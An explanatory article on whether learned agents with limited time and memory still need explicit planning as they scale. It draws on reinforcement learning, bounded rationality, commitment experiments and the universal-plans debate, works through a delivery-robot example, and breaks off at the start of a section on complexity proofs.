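# Do learned agents with limited resources still need explicit planning as they scale?

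## What explicit planning is and why its need is disputed

An agent plans explicitly when it generates possible courses of action and compares their predicted outcomes before acting. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and takes actions that change them, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. Many artificial agents now act without comparing outcomes. They use a trained neural network to choose an action directly from an observation, and this works well in many tasks. Researchers therefore disagree about whether bigger networks, richer sensing and wider sets of actions will make planning unnecessary, or whether any agent with limited time, memory and knowledge will still need it.

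Some of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. Sutton and Barto, in their 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), use the word for any computation that takes a model of the environment and produces or improves a way of acting, even if it happens long before the action. Cognitive scientists tend to mean something narrower. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the best. Explicit planning is planning in this narrower sense, with the added condition that an observer can identify the steps and give them more or less time.

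### A delivery robot at a locked door

A delivery robot taking a parcel to an office finds the door on its usual route locked. Its next move depends on its design.

The simplest design is a reactive rule, such as ringing the bell and waiting if a door does not open. Such a rule is a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to an action. This rule does not depend on where other routes lead, so the robot rings and waits even on a Sunday, when the building is empty. Most policies today are trained networks, which can be far more elaborate.

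A planning robot has a world model, a representation that predicts what follows from an action, such as a floor map with a rough chance that each door is open. The robot lists its options (ring, go round by the back corridor, leave the parcel in the mailroom), predicts where each leads, and picks the best. With three options this takes almost no time, but K options at each of N steps give K<sup>N</sup> sequences, as Kuperwajs and colleagues point out, so three options at each of twelve junctions already make 531,441 routes. Larger planners therefore rely on search, a procedure that builds and compares many possible futures but usually leaves most possibilities unexplored. Monte Carlo tree search, a well-known example, simulates futures from the current state, averages their results, and steers later simulations towards the options that have done well so far. Many search programs also use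 a value function, an estimate of the total future reward obtainable from a state, so that they can stop a simulation early and use the estimate in place of the rest.

The designers could also run the planner overnight on millions of imagined doors, record its answers, and train a network to reproduce them. This is called amortised planning. Most of the computation happens in advance, and at the door the network computes its answer in a single pass. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) did this for chess. It used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to evaluate some 15 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each, then trained networks to predict those values. The resulting player scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It compares moves but never generates the positions that would follow, so it does not plan explicitly.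 It plays strongly, though it does not fully match Stockfish.

In another design, the robot sets out with a plan for its whole round. It will visit the east wing first, then at ten o'clock take the lift, which it shares with another robot. When it finds the door locked, it looks for another way to the same office and keeps the rest of the plan, including its slot at the lift. Commitment means keeping to an adopted plan in this way, without weighing every alternative again at each step.

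An onlooker could not tell all of these robots apart from one delivery, because the planner and the network trained on its answers may both turn towards the back corridor. But they respond differently when conditions change. For example, extra time lets the planner examine more routes but does not help a network that makes one fixed pass.

A network may also plan without anyone having built a planner into it. In internal planning, such a network represents future actions and uses them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define this in a testable way in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, which studies a network that solves box-pushing puzzles. They say a network causally represents a plan when a simple model can read the future actions off the network's internal activity and altering that activity changes the actions to match. They use "search" to mean generating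 several plans, evaluating them and selecting one. Their network met the conditions for holding a plan, but they found no clear sign that it weighed competing plans against each other. These are separate abilities, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

### Why logic never requires planning

Suppose the designers score the robot's work. Handing over the parcel earns 10 points and leaving it in the mailroom earns 2. Ringing the bell loses 1 point for the time it takes, and somebody answers in 30% of cases. Taking the back corridor loses 4 points and leads to an entrance that is always open. The robot makes one choice at the locked door and one more afterwards.

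| First action | Immediate reward | What can follow | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring the bell | −1 | 30%: door opens, hand over (+10); 70%: no answer, mailroom (+2) | −1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.4 |
| Back corridor | −4 | Entrance open: hand over (+10) or mailroom (+2) | −4 + 10 = 6 |

A robot that looked only at the immediate reward would ring, because −1 is higher than −4. A planner works through both steps and takes the corridor. A third robot has only the two numbers in the last column, with no map, and simulates nothing. It correctly takes the corridor because that action has the larger number.

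Those numbers are exact action values, and the usual symbol for them is Q\*. For a state s and an action a,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards (1 in the example). The formula gives the expected total discounted reward from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that has Q\* for every state and action can therefore behave optimally by picking the action with the largest value each time. Sutton and Barto describe the function as a cache of the results of the lookahead an agent would otherwise have to do.

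So no task logically requires planning, but Q\* is hard to obtain. Sutton and Barto list three assumptions behind computing it exactly: accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves, enough computation to finish, and a state description that contains everything relevant to the future. All three rarely hold at once. Backgammon meets the first and third, but it has about 10<sup>20</sup> states, and they estimate that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. Even for the robot's building, the table grows quickly. Twenty doors, each open or locked, make 1,048,576 combinations, and a complete table needs an entry for each combination at every place the robot might stand.

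A trained network avoids the table by generalising from examples, but this introduces errors. If the network estimates the value of ringing at 6.5 when the true value is 3.4, the robot rings and loses 2.6 points on average. A planner with a correct map could contain the same faulty network and still choose well, because looking two steps ahead takes it to the end of the task, so it never has to consult the estimate. Sutton and Barto write that deeper search usually leads to better choices when the model is perfect and the value estimates are not, though they note exceptions and the response is slower. In the backgammon program TD-Gammon, deeper search improved the moves but made each one take longer.

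But planning can also go wrong where a lookup would not. If builders have shut the back entrance and the map still shows it as open, the planner computes 6 for a route whose real value is −2 (the agent loses 4 points, then gains 2 for the mailroom). A network trained since the closure could have learned the correct value. Planning relies on an accurate world model instead of accurate stored values, and which of the two is easier to get right varies by task. The dispute is therefore about what limited agents can learn, store and compute.

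### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who say that agents need planning may be making any of four claims, and a result that settles one often doesn't settle the others.

The claim that agents need planning may mean that they need it at decision time, when they must choose an action. The direct test is to remove or shorten a trained agent's search just before it acts and measure how much its performance drops. Repeating this with larger networks shows whether the drop shrinks with scale. Proofs can also help by establishing limits on what a network of a given size can compute in one pass. Comparing two agents with different training histories gives much weaker evidence, because the training may explain the gap in performance.

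A different claim is that planning matters only in training. Sutton and Barto call this use background planning and illustrate it with a maze of 47 positions. Their agent keeps a table of action values and remembers what followed each move. After every real step, it replays some remembered moves and updates the table from them. The agent needed about 25 runs through the maze to reach near-optimal behaviour with no replayed moves, about five runs with five replayed moves per step, and only three with fifty. In every case it chose its actions by looking up their values in the table. The experiment supports planning in training as a way to learn faster from little experience. It does not show that planning is necessary even in training, because the agent that replayed nothing also reached near-optimal behaviour.

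The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues belongs in the same category. It plays without search, but a search engine computed every value it learned from. Although the network is good evidence about whether an agent must search when choosing a move, it is poor evidence that an agent could do without search altogether. To test whether training needs planning, experimenters have to remove the planner from training and keep the agent's procedure for choosing actions unchanged.

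Another claim is that planning must be a separate component, with its own world model and its own procedure for comparing futures. Behaviour alone cannot settle this, because a single network might do the same work internally. Evidence comes from reading and altering the activity of trained networks, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, and from matched comparisons between systems with and without a built-in planner. A network that planned internally would count against the need for a separate planner, but would not show that planning itself is unnecessary.

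An agent can plan without committing to its plan. In Sutton and Barto's account of decision-time planning, the agent plans, takes one action, and plans again at the next state. The philosopher Michael Bratman, by contrast, made commitment central to his account of what plans are for. Experiments can test how useful commitment is by varying how many steps an agent carries out before it reconsiders, how many resources reconsidering takes, and how quickly the world changes. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) tests commitment in language models, using two text environments where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Committing to more steps risks failed actions when an assumption proves wrong, while committing to fewer requires more calls to the model. The paper recommends committing further ahead in familiar settings with little at stake, and less far in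 unfamiliar ones where mistakes are serious.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) models an agent that can patch a damaged plan or make a new one. When making a new plan takes no resources, the agent's only reason to keep the old one is that changing it would disrupt coordination, though it may still patch small damage if small patches also take no resources. The delivery robot, even with unlimited computation, would still have a reason to keep its ten o'clock slot at the lift, because the other robot has planned its own round around it. Faster hardware could therefore weaken the case for commitment based on saving computation without weakening the case based on coordination.

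### The main positions

One camp expects learning to replace explicit planning. Rodney Brooks, who built robots that responded to their sensors without a central world model, held a related view earlier. The modern version relies on training. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes methods by which language-model agents learn to internalise planning. How far learning can replace explicit planning seems to depend on the task. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) reports learned policies for standard planning puzzles. The policy for Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, has five rules and does no search, and the policies for Ferry (moving cars by boat) and Miconic (running a lift) don't search either. For other puzzles in the same collections, the learned policies include rules that search among alternatives, so part of what was learned is when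 to search.

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that search and learning are the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation. He finds that over 70 years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while and then stopped helping, and more general methods that used more computation overtook it. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with values learned from self-play.

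Sutton's essay gives some support to both sides. He argues against building in "how we think we think", which would rule out a hand-drawn scheme of goals and subgoals for the robot. Yet he names search as one of the two methods worth keeping. The essay is limited evidence for planning, because the successes of search he cites come from board games, where the rules supply a perfect world model and the agent doesn't have to learn one. He credits learning for the progress in speech and vision. He also doesn't distinguish search at decision time from search in training.

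In a recent example from outside board games, learning and search both improve results, but by different amounts. *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) studies a mobile charger that must keep a network of sensors alive and has about 1,125 possible stops to choose from. A learned component narrows these to 32 candidates, and a short search picks among them. Replacing the learned proposals with uniform ones lowered sensor survival by 8.8 points. In a network of 250 sensors, the search kept roughly 3.5 more alive than acting directly on the learned policy did. Nearly all of that gain came from looking one step beyond the first choice. The paper does not rule out that a better-trained policy could do without the search.

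Others, including Yann LeCun, hold that planning is indispensable and that machines should learn world models to plan with. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) supports a version of this view for language-model agents. An agent that always takes the step with the best immediate score can end up with a worse result later. Keeping several partial sequences does not fix this if the agent still ranks them by the scores collected so far. The locked door is a small example, since ringing has the better immediate score. But the argument applies only to agents that score steps locally. An agent with accurate long-run values also considers one action at a time, and it takes the corridor. Showing that planning is indispensable therefore requires showing that agents cannot learn accurate enough values, which depends on the task and the learner.

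The last position is that an agent should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in its action outweighs the time and computation required. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to robots and other embodied agents, and counts every call to the planner against explicit limits on delay and on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. On this view, a robot whose lift is about to close should act on its network's immediate output, but should search if it has five idle minutes. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model of human choice based on the same trade-off, called plan-until-habit, in which a person simulates a few steps ahead and relies on values learned from past experience for everything beyond. The model reproduces the effect of time pressure on how deeply people plan and their gradual shift towards habit as a task becomes familiar.

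## Why an agent with limited time would plan

Thinking takes time, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that some change will undermine the assumptions it is reasoning from. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) builds a theory of planning around this problem for resource-bounded agents, meaning people or robots that cannot do arbitrarily large computations in a fixed time. Suppose the delivery robot spends four minutes comparing every possible order for its stops, and the lift breaks down in the third minute. The robot will choose the order that would have been best if the lift still worked.

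Neither of the main theories of the time dealt with this. In decision theory, an agent chooses from a list of options the one with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent with unlimited computation could redo that calculation at every instant, but a real agent can't. AI planning programs worked out sequences of steps towards a goal, but they typically assumed that nothing would change between the start of planning and the start of acting. Some monitored their plans and replanned when something unexpected happened, but even these assumed that nothing would change while they replanned.

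Herbert Simon had begun studying decisions under such limits in the early 1950s, a subject he called bounded rationality. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (2001), trace research on resource-bounded agents back to him. Simon held that real decision-makers "satisfice", meaning they search until they find a good enough option, then stop. A satisficing robot that wants any route under three minutes will accept one that takes 2:50 and never discover the one that takes 2:10. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies Simon's idea to agents that run on large trained models. Such an agent has to decide what to do and how much computation, money and human attention to spend on deciding.

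### How adopted plans limit thinking

Bratman and his co-authors proposed that an agent's existing plans should reduce the thinking it still has to do. Suppose the robot has a plan to take the lift at ten. It can now focus on how to reach the lift in time and ignore any errand that would make it late. It can also assume, when it plans the rest of its morning, that it will be upstairs shortly after ten.

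Plans save time only if they are fairly stable, because an agent that constantly reconsidered them would lose the benefit. But the agent also has limited knowledge, so a detailed plan for the distant future is likely to go wrong. Plans should therefore be partial. A delivery robot may know what it will do at nine and at ten without having planned the time between. It may also have decided to deliver a parcel without having chosen a corridor.

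Another reason to leave details open is that the planner may not know them yet. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock points out that a person can plan to fly to Los Angeles before knowing the flight times and look them up later. A plan with few unnecessary details is also less likely to clash with whatever the person needs to plan next.

The 1988 architecture turns these ideas into a set of connected processes. It stores the agent's beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for achieving common results. New options come from two of the processes. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete each incomplete plan. It can do this at any time, but must do so before the plan becomes impossible to carry out. The opportunity analyser detects changes in the surroundings and proposes options that serve no existing plan, such as picking up an unexpected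 parcel or avoiding a wet floor.

Every option then goes to the compatibility filter, which checks whether it fits the agent's existing plans. Options that fit go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs competing options. The winner becomes an intention and joins the agent's plans. An option that doesn't fit goes no further unless it meets one of the conditions in the filter override, which are serious enough to reopen a plan. The agent then weighs the option against the plan it conflicts with, and may still keep the plan.

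At 9:50, for example, the robot has one delivery left before its slot at the lift. The means-end reasoner proposes the main corridor and the back corridor. The opportunity analyser proposes a two-minute stop at a charging point and a fifteen-minute trip to the lobby for another parcel. The filter passes both corridors and the charging stop, but blocks the lobby trip because it overlaps with the lift slot. If the lobby parcel were urgent medicine, the override would make the robot reconsider the lift slot.

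The time saved depends on the filter being much quicker than deliberation. If ten options turn up in an hour and each takes two minutes to weigh, weighing them all takes twenty minutes. A filter that takes one second per option and passes only two of them cuts the total to a little over four minutes. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the filter could check for overlaps in time and place, because fast algorithms exist for an important class of such checks. They accept that a fast filter may pass some options that conflict with the agent's plans and block some that don't.

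This is a good argument for commitment in an agent that deliberates, but a weaker one for deliberating at all, because a robot that acts on a trained network's immediate output spends no time deliberating that commitment could save. The 1988 paper mentions a rival approach of this kind in a footnote, citing Brooks among others, in which the agent's knowledge is compiled in advance so that it need not reason explicitly while acting. Amortised planning is a similar modern approach.

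### Caution and boldness

The hardest part of the design is deciding what should trigger the override. Bratman and his co-authors call an agent cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of an incompatible option, and bold when it keeps to the plan anyway. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has gone to fix a faulty display and has brought a new picture tube because it expects the old one to have burnt out.

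| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off and nothing else is wrong | Reconsiders, then turns up the contrast | Caution pays, because the new tube would have cost far more |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, then repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because repair is only slightly better and the comparison took time |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | Caution doesn't pay, because the plan stayed the same |
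| A spare tube of a different kind, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on | Boldness doesn't pay |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would hold up important work | Carries on | Boldness pays |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube and still does the right thing, because the time lost comparing the tubes would have outweighed the benefit of using the better one.

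No override could get every case right. An agent would have to know the result of its deliberation beforehand to reconsider only when that will lead to a worthwhile change. As the paper notes, such an agent might as well adopt the new option straight away. A designer can only shift the balance between needless reconsideration and missed improvements. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider replacing one, and will sometimes waste time on an old tube that needed replacing anyway. If two replacement tubes differ very little, Rosie should usually use the one it brought, and will sometimes miss an easy improvement.

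### When further thinking pays

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991) put a number on the choice between thinking and acting. They treat each computation as an action with its own expected value. At any moment the agent has a default action α, the one it would take if it stopped thinking now. In the form that Schut and Wooldridge give, and with the cost of time written in, the net value of a computation c is

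$$V(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i u_i\right] - \mathbb{E}[u_\alpha] - TC(|c|)$$

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the agent's estimate of the value of action i after the computation, |c| is how long the computation takes, and TC is the loss from acting that much later. The agent repeatedly runs the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive value, then takes the default action.

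Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is worth either 0 or 16 with equal chance. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that acts at once chooses A and gets 10. If the agent first thinks long enough to find out what B is worth, it takes B when B is worth 16 and A when B is worth 0, for an average of 13. If the time spent thinking lowers the result by 2, the agent still gets 1 more on average than it would by acting at once.

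Changing the numbers changes the answer:

| Possible values of B (equal chance) | Result without thinking | Result with thinking | Cost of thinking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 16 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 or 9 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| 6 or 12 | 10 | 11 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 or 12 | 10 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Better learning can reduce the need to deliberate in two ways. If training has taught the agent that B is worth either 7 or 9, further thinking doesn't help, because A is better in both cases. Training could also teach the network to recognise immediately which situations have a valuable B, and the agent would then get 13 on average without any thinking.

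The last two rows show the opposite effect. When B is worth 6 or 12, thinking is a mistake at a cost of 2 but worthwhile at a cost of 0.5. Faster hardware lowers this cost, so more thinking becomes worthwhile. Scale can therefore make thinking either more or less worthwhile. The formula alone isn't enough to predict which effect will be larger, because that depends on how much uncertainty training leaves in a particular task and how quickly the cost of thinking falls.

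The agent also needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose a network wrongly learns that B is worth 7 or 9, when B is still worth 0 or 16. An agent that trusts the network will choose without thinking, and each time it will miss the net gain of 1 that thinking would have brought. Larger networks remove the need to think only where their confidence matches their accuracy.

An agent usually can't work out the exact value of a computation, because one computation may be useful only as preparation for another. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by having the agent judge each step as if it were the last before acting. This can make an agent stop too early. Suppose A is worth 10, and a shortcut is worth 20 if two doors are both open and 0 otherwise. Each door is open half the time, and each check subtracts 1 from the agent's result. If the agent checks only one door and finds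 it open, the shortcut's average value rises to 10, the same as A, so the first check appears worthless. But an agent that checks the second door whenever the first is open will find both open a quarter of the time. Its average result is 12.5 before subtracting an average of 1.5 for the checks, which leaves 11, or 1 more than A.

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy studied the related problem of how to divide limited thinking time between several questions. They used anytime algorithms, which an agent can stop at any point to get an answer, and which give better answers the longer they run. One of their examples is a robot courier that must choose both the order of its stops and the path between them. Suppose successive minutes of thought about the order would save it 5, 2 and 0.5 minutes of travel, while successive minutes on the path would save 3 and 1. With three minutes to think, the robot should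 spend two on the order and one on the path, saving 10 minutes in total. Their scheduling method also accounts for deadlines, since thinking about the order of stops doesn't help after the robot must commit to it.

### Choosing the best program

Calculating the value of thinking also takes time. An agent that tried to make every such calculation perfectly could spend longer deciding whether to think than it would have spent thinking. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoid this regress by looking for the best program for the agent to run, instead of the best action or sequence of computations, as in earlier theories.

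They compare this standard, bounded optimality, with three others. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which no real agent can do outside trivial environments, because choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started deliberating. A chess program could be calculatively rational and still take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to move. An agent with metalevel rationality chooses the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, but making that choice can be harder than the original problem.

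Bounded optimality starts from a particular machine M and a particular environment E. The machine can run only a limited set of programs, L<sub>M</sub>. If V is the score that a program achieves over its whole life in that environment, then the bounded-optimal program is

$$l^* = \underset{l \in L_M}{\arg\max}\; V(l, M, E)$$

The time that a program spends thinking needs no separate term here. A slow program acts late, and its score suffers accordingly.

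This definition doesn't require the best program to plan. Russell and Subramanian start from what an agent does and deliberately leave open "whether it thinks at all". They say this makes room for researchers such as Brooks, who reject the need for planning.

Whether an agent should plan may depend on its hardware. Suppose the delivery robot can run either a lookup program that averages 8 points per delivery or a planning program that would average 10 but loses 3 through delay. The lookup program is better, by 8 points to 7. On a processor three times as fast, the planning program loses only 1 point and is better, by 9 to 8. If a larger memory then lets the lookup program store better values and average 9.5, the lookup program is better again.

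Simon's satisficing agents could also be tuned to their limits, but only by adjusting their threshold for "good enough". Russell and Subramanian note that researchers could calculate the best threshold for certain problems. Bounded optimality compares whole designs, including designs that don't satisfice.

The definition is hard to apply. Russell and Subramanian prove that certain programs are bounded optimal, but only for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail-sorting facility. Sanmay Das adds that a designer has to specify which problems the agent should expect to face, with no obvious way to choose them, and that even then, finding the best program is usually computationally out of reach. Training a neural network is also a search for a good program within a machine's limits, but it is not guaranteed to find the best one. So if a trained network does not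 plan, the best program for the same hardware might still do so.

### Choosing plans instead of single acts

Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that rational agents should choose plans, and that a single act is rational because it belongs to a well-chosen plan. This reason for planning doesn't depend on saving time. In his main example, an agent must move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. It can make two trips, or overload the truck and take both at once, at some risk to the springs.

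Suppose delivering the gold is worth 100 and delivering the silver 60, each trip costs 10, and overloading the truck causes 30 of damage on average. Taking only the gold is then worth 90, taking only the silver is worth 50, and taking both together is worth 120, so an agent that judges each act on its own will overload the truck. But making two trips is worth 140. Taking only the gold is the right first act, and the agent can see this only if it takes the second trip into account.

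But as in the locked door example, an agent with accurate long-run values would also choose correctly, because training could have taught it to take the later trip for the silver into account.

Pollock would reply that no agent can prepare for everything in advance. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of the world faces 2<sup>300</sup> possible situations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, so a "universal plan" with a separate instruction for each one is infeasible. He concedes that a very simple robot, perhaps one that delivers mail, might manage with something like this, but he thinks a planetary rover could not.

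A few instructions can sometimes cover a huge number of situations, though, as one of Pollock's own examples shows. A table holds 300 blocks, half of them likely to be greasy. Pressing a block's button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to lift the block. The arm always lifts a dry block but lifts a greasy one only a tenth of the time, and each block it removes earns $100. The agent has 300 chances to press a button, and can pay $1 to look at the table between presses. Pollock calculates that the agent could reach more than 10<sup>744</sup> different states of knowledge about the blocks. Yet people quickly see that it should press each button once and never look.

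Pollock concludes from this that a planner needs to consider only the situations its own plan might lead to. But "press the next button" is also a simple policy, and an agent could learn it and then act without considering any futures. Whether planning is necessary therefore depends on whether a compact rule can capture good behaviour, which the number of possible situations does not determine.

Pollock also argues that agents should not look for the best possible plan, because there usually isn't one. As long as an agent can add more goals to a plan, it can nearly always find a higher-scoring one. Suppose delivering a document to office 1 is worth 8, delivering one to office 2 is worth 7, and recharging the battery is worth 5. Going to office 1 looks better than going to office 2, but going to office 2 and then recharging is worth 12. Going to office 1 and then recharging is worth 13, and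 adding some further errand to the office 2 plan would make it better again.

His alternative is to improve the agent's plans bit by bit. He calls the combination of everything the agent currently plans to do its master plan, M. The agent should make a change C if this increases the expected value of the whole:

$$EV(M \,\Delta\, C) - EV(M) > 0$$

Here M Δ C is the master plan after the change, which may add some smaller plans and delete others. A robot truck that learns of a cheaper petrol station should add the new stop and delete the old one in the same change, because it can fill its tank only once. When it is time to act, the agent follows the best master plan it has found.

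This differs from Simon's satisficing, in which an agent stops searching once a plan reaches its threshold. Pollock's agent will act on any plan better than doing nothing, but will replace that plan whenever it finds a better one. This approach suits Pollock's question in his book *Thinking about Acting* of what an agent should do given all its actual limitations.

The method saves work only if most plans can be judged separately. Pollock assumes that the value of two plans together is ordinarily the sum of their separate values, and that an agent can find the exceptions with a reasonable amount of computation. This seems plausible for a robot with a few unrelated errands, but less so when many tasks need the same battery, truck or hour, since a small change to one may then affect all the others.

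### Commitment in a changing world

Martha Pollack, who co-developed the 1988 architecture, and Marc Ringuette introduced a simulated environment called Tileworld in 1990. In the version that Schut and Wooldridge describe, an agent moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles. Holes and other objects appear and disappear at rates that the experimenter sets. The agent scores points for each hole it fills, so it misses points if it spends too long thinking or pursues a hole that has gone.

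In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to measure how an agent's commitment to its plans affected its performance. The agent picked a hole, planned a path to it, and scored points by arriving before it vanished. They compared agents that replanned after every step, after every four steps, or only at the end of the plan. They also varied how long planning took and how quickly the world changed.

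A small calculation shows why those settings matter. Suppose a hole is twelve steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. An agent that plans once arrives after 14 units. One that replans every four steps makes three plans and arrives after 18, and one that replans at every step arrives after 36. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the agent that replans at every step fails to reach it. But if the hole disappears after the third step, the agent that planned once wastes nine steps, the one that replans every four steps wastes one, and the one that replans at every step wastes none.

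The results followed this pattern. Agents that kept to their plans did well when the world changed slowly, and slower planning did the most harm to the agent that replanned at every step. Frequent replanning became more useful when the world changed quickly and planning took little time. Agents that committed to a plan but replanned when their target vanished performed best. In the example above, such an agent arrives after 14 units if the hole is still there, and gives up as soon as the hole disappears. It plans as rarely as the boldest agent, but wastes much less time when the hole disappears early. Like the filter override in the 1988 architecture, this trigger picks out a change that is easy to notice and almost certain to make the old plan useless.

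The experiment is good evidence about how often a planning agent should replan, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent needs to plan, because every agent in the comparison planned. The agents also had perfect information about the grid, so they always knew when a hole had disappeared. A robot with a camera might miss the change, or abandon a good plan because a shadow hid its target. The programmers also built the path planner by hand and gave it the rules of the grid, so the agents never acted on a mistaken world model.

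Learned agents may also fall at either end of the range of planning times that Kinny and Georgeff tested. A small network that picks an action in a few milliseconds can decide afresh at every step with hardly any delay, so committing to a plan would save it little computation. A language model that writes out long reasoning before each action is closer to their slow planner, so when it reconsiders its plan matters a great deal. Tileworld's designers set this timing by hand, whereas some newer agents learn when to plan.

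## Proofs about how far a trained network can go without planning

A complete table of responses for the building with 20 doors needs 1,048,576 entries for each place the robot might stand, but a planner's map needs only 20 lines, each listing a door and the two places it joins. A trained network has to compress the table into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Mathematicians can prove some things about when that is possible.

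### The dispute over universal plans

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed giving a robot a "universal plan" that specifies in advance what to do in every situation. A conventional planner works out a single sequence of actions and has to start again when something interferes. A robot with a universal plan checks at each moment which conditions hold and takes the action listed for them, so it has a response ready even if somebody sabotages its work. A planning program builds the universal plan beforehand, which makes it an early form of amortised planning.

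In 1989, Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would usually be too large to store. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, which excludes the instruction to stop and think. Suppose the robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and a outputs that it can each switch on or off. The number of possible universal plans is

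$$(2^a)^{2^n}$$

An engineer who builds a plan as a circuit of g gates, each with two inputs, can build at most

$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

different circuits, because there are 16 types of gate and each of the 2g + a inputs connects to one of g + n signals. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size.

For 20 doors and a single yes-or-no output, there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> plans but only about 2<sup>24,000</sup> circuits of 1,000 gates. The number of circuits doesn't match the number of plans until circuits have about 31,000 gates, so a typical plan needs at least that many. With 40 doors, it needs at least about 15 billion gates.

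The argument assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. It also concerns a typical function, and a particular robot's task may be far from typical. Ginsberg accepted that a robot could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, and he thought an approximate plan would do for walking or playing a video game. But he expected a robot without a planner to be permanently limited by what its designers had foreseen.

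One of Ginsberg's examples was a puzzle in which a robot stacks nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 362,880 possible arrangements. Nils Nilsson had already written a universal plan for this puzzle, but his robot had special sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move first. Ginsberg replied that with such sensors the plan was hardly surprising. Richer sensing can remove the need for planning at the moment of action, but sometimes only because the sensors compute what a planner otherwise would.

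Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument would also rule out vision, because it applies to arbitrary functions with many inputs and an image has many pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure, and he expected the relation between perception and action to have structure too. Ginsberg had noticed a similar difficulty, since a planning program also runs on a circuit. He defended planners by arguing that people do solve such problems by working out what to do, in a world that behaves predictably. Chapman thought the same predictability would allow compact rules.

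Chapman supported this with Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks. Its visual system can place a few movable markers on the scene and identify what lies under each for the rest of the program. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack it is copying and finds another block with the same letter. It moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place, and moves the marker on the original stack up one block. It repeats this routine until that marker reaches empty space. Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10<sup>56</sup> ways. The circuit that chose its actions had 152 gates, and Blockhead acted correctly in every arrangement.

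Blockhead manages this by ignoring almost everything, including which blocks are on top of the one it is clearing. The markers also give it a small memory, so it can act differently in two identical scenes, which Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan doesn't allow. But the 152 gates exclude the visual system, which read the positions of the simulated blocks directly instead of analysing an image. Blockhead is also evidence about only one kind of task, and Chapman himself wrote that many tasks require making and using plans.

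Schoppers (1989) argued in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* that storing responses takes memory but shortens the average time needed to choose one. He defended using more memory, but not a complete table. Ginsberg (1989) distinguished in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* between a plan that specifies an action for every situation and a cache that covers only some of them, mostly with the results of earlier planning. A robot with such a cache still needs a planner for the situations it leaves out.

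### Why no rule can be both small and fast on every problem

Later work proved results about actual planning problems instead of counting arbitrary functions. In these proofs, a quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The table of door combinations grows exponentially because it doubles with every extra door.

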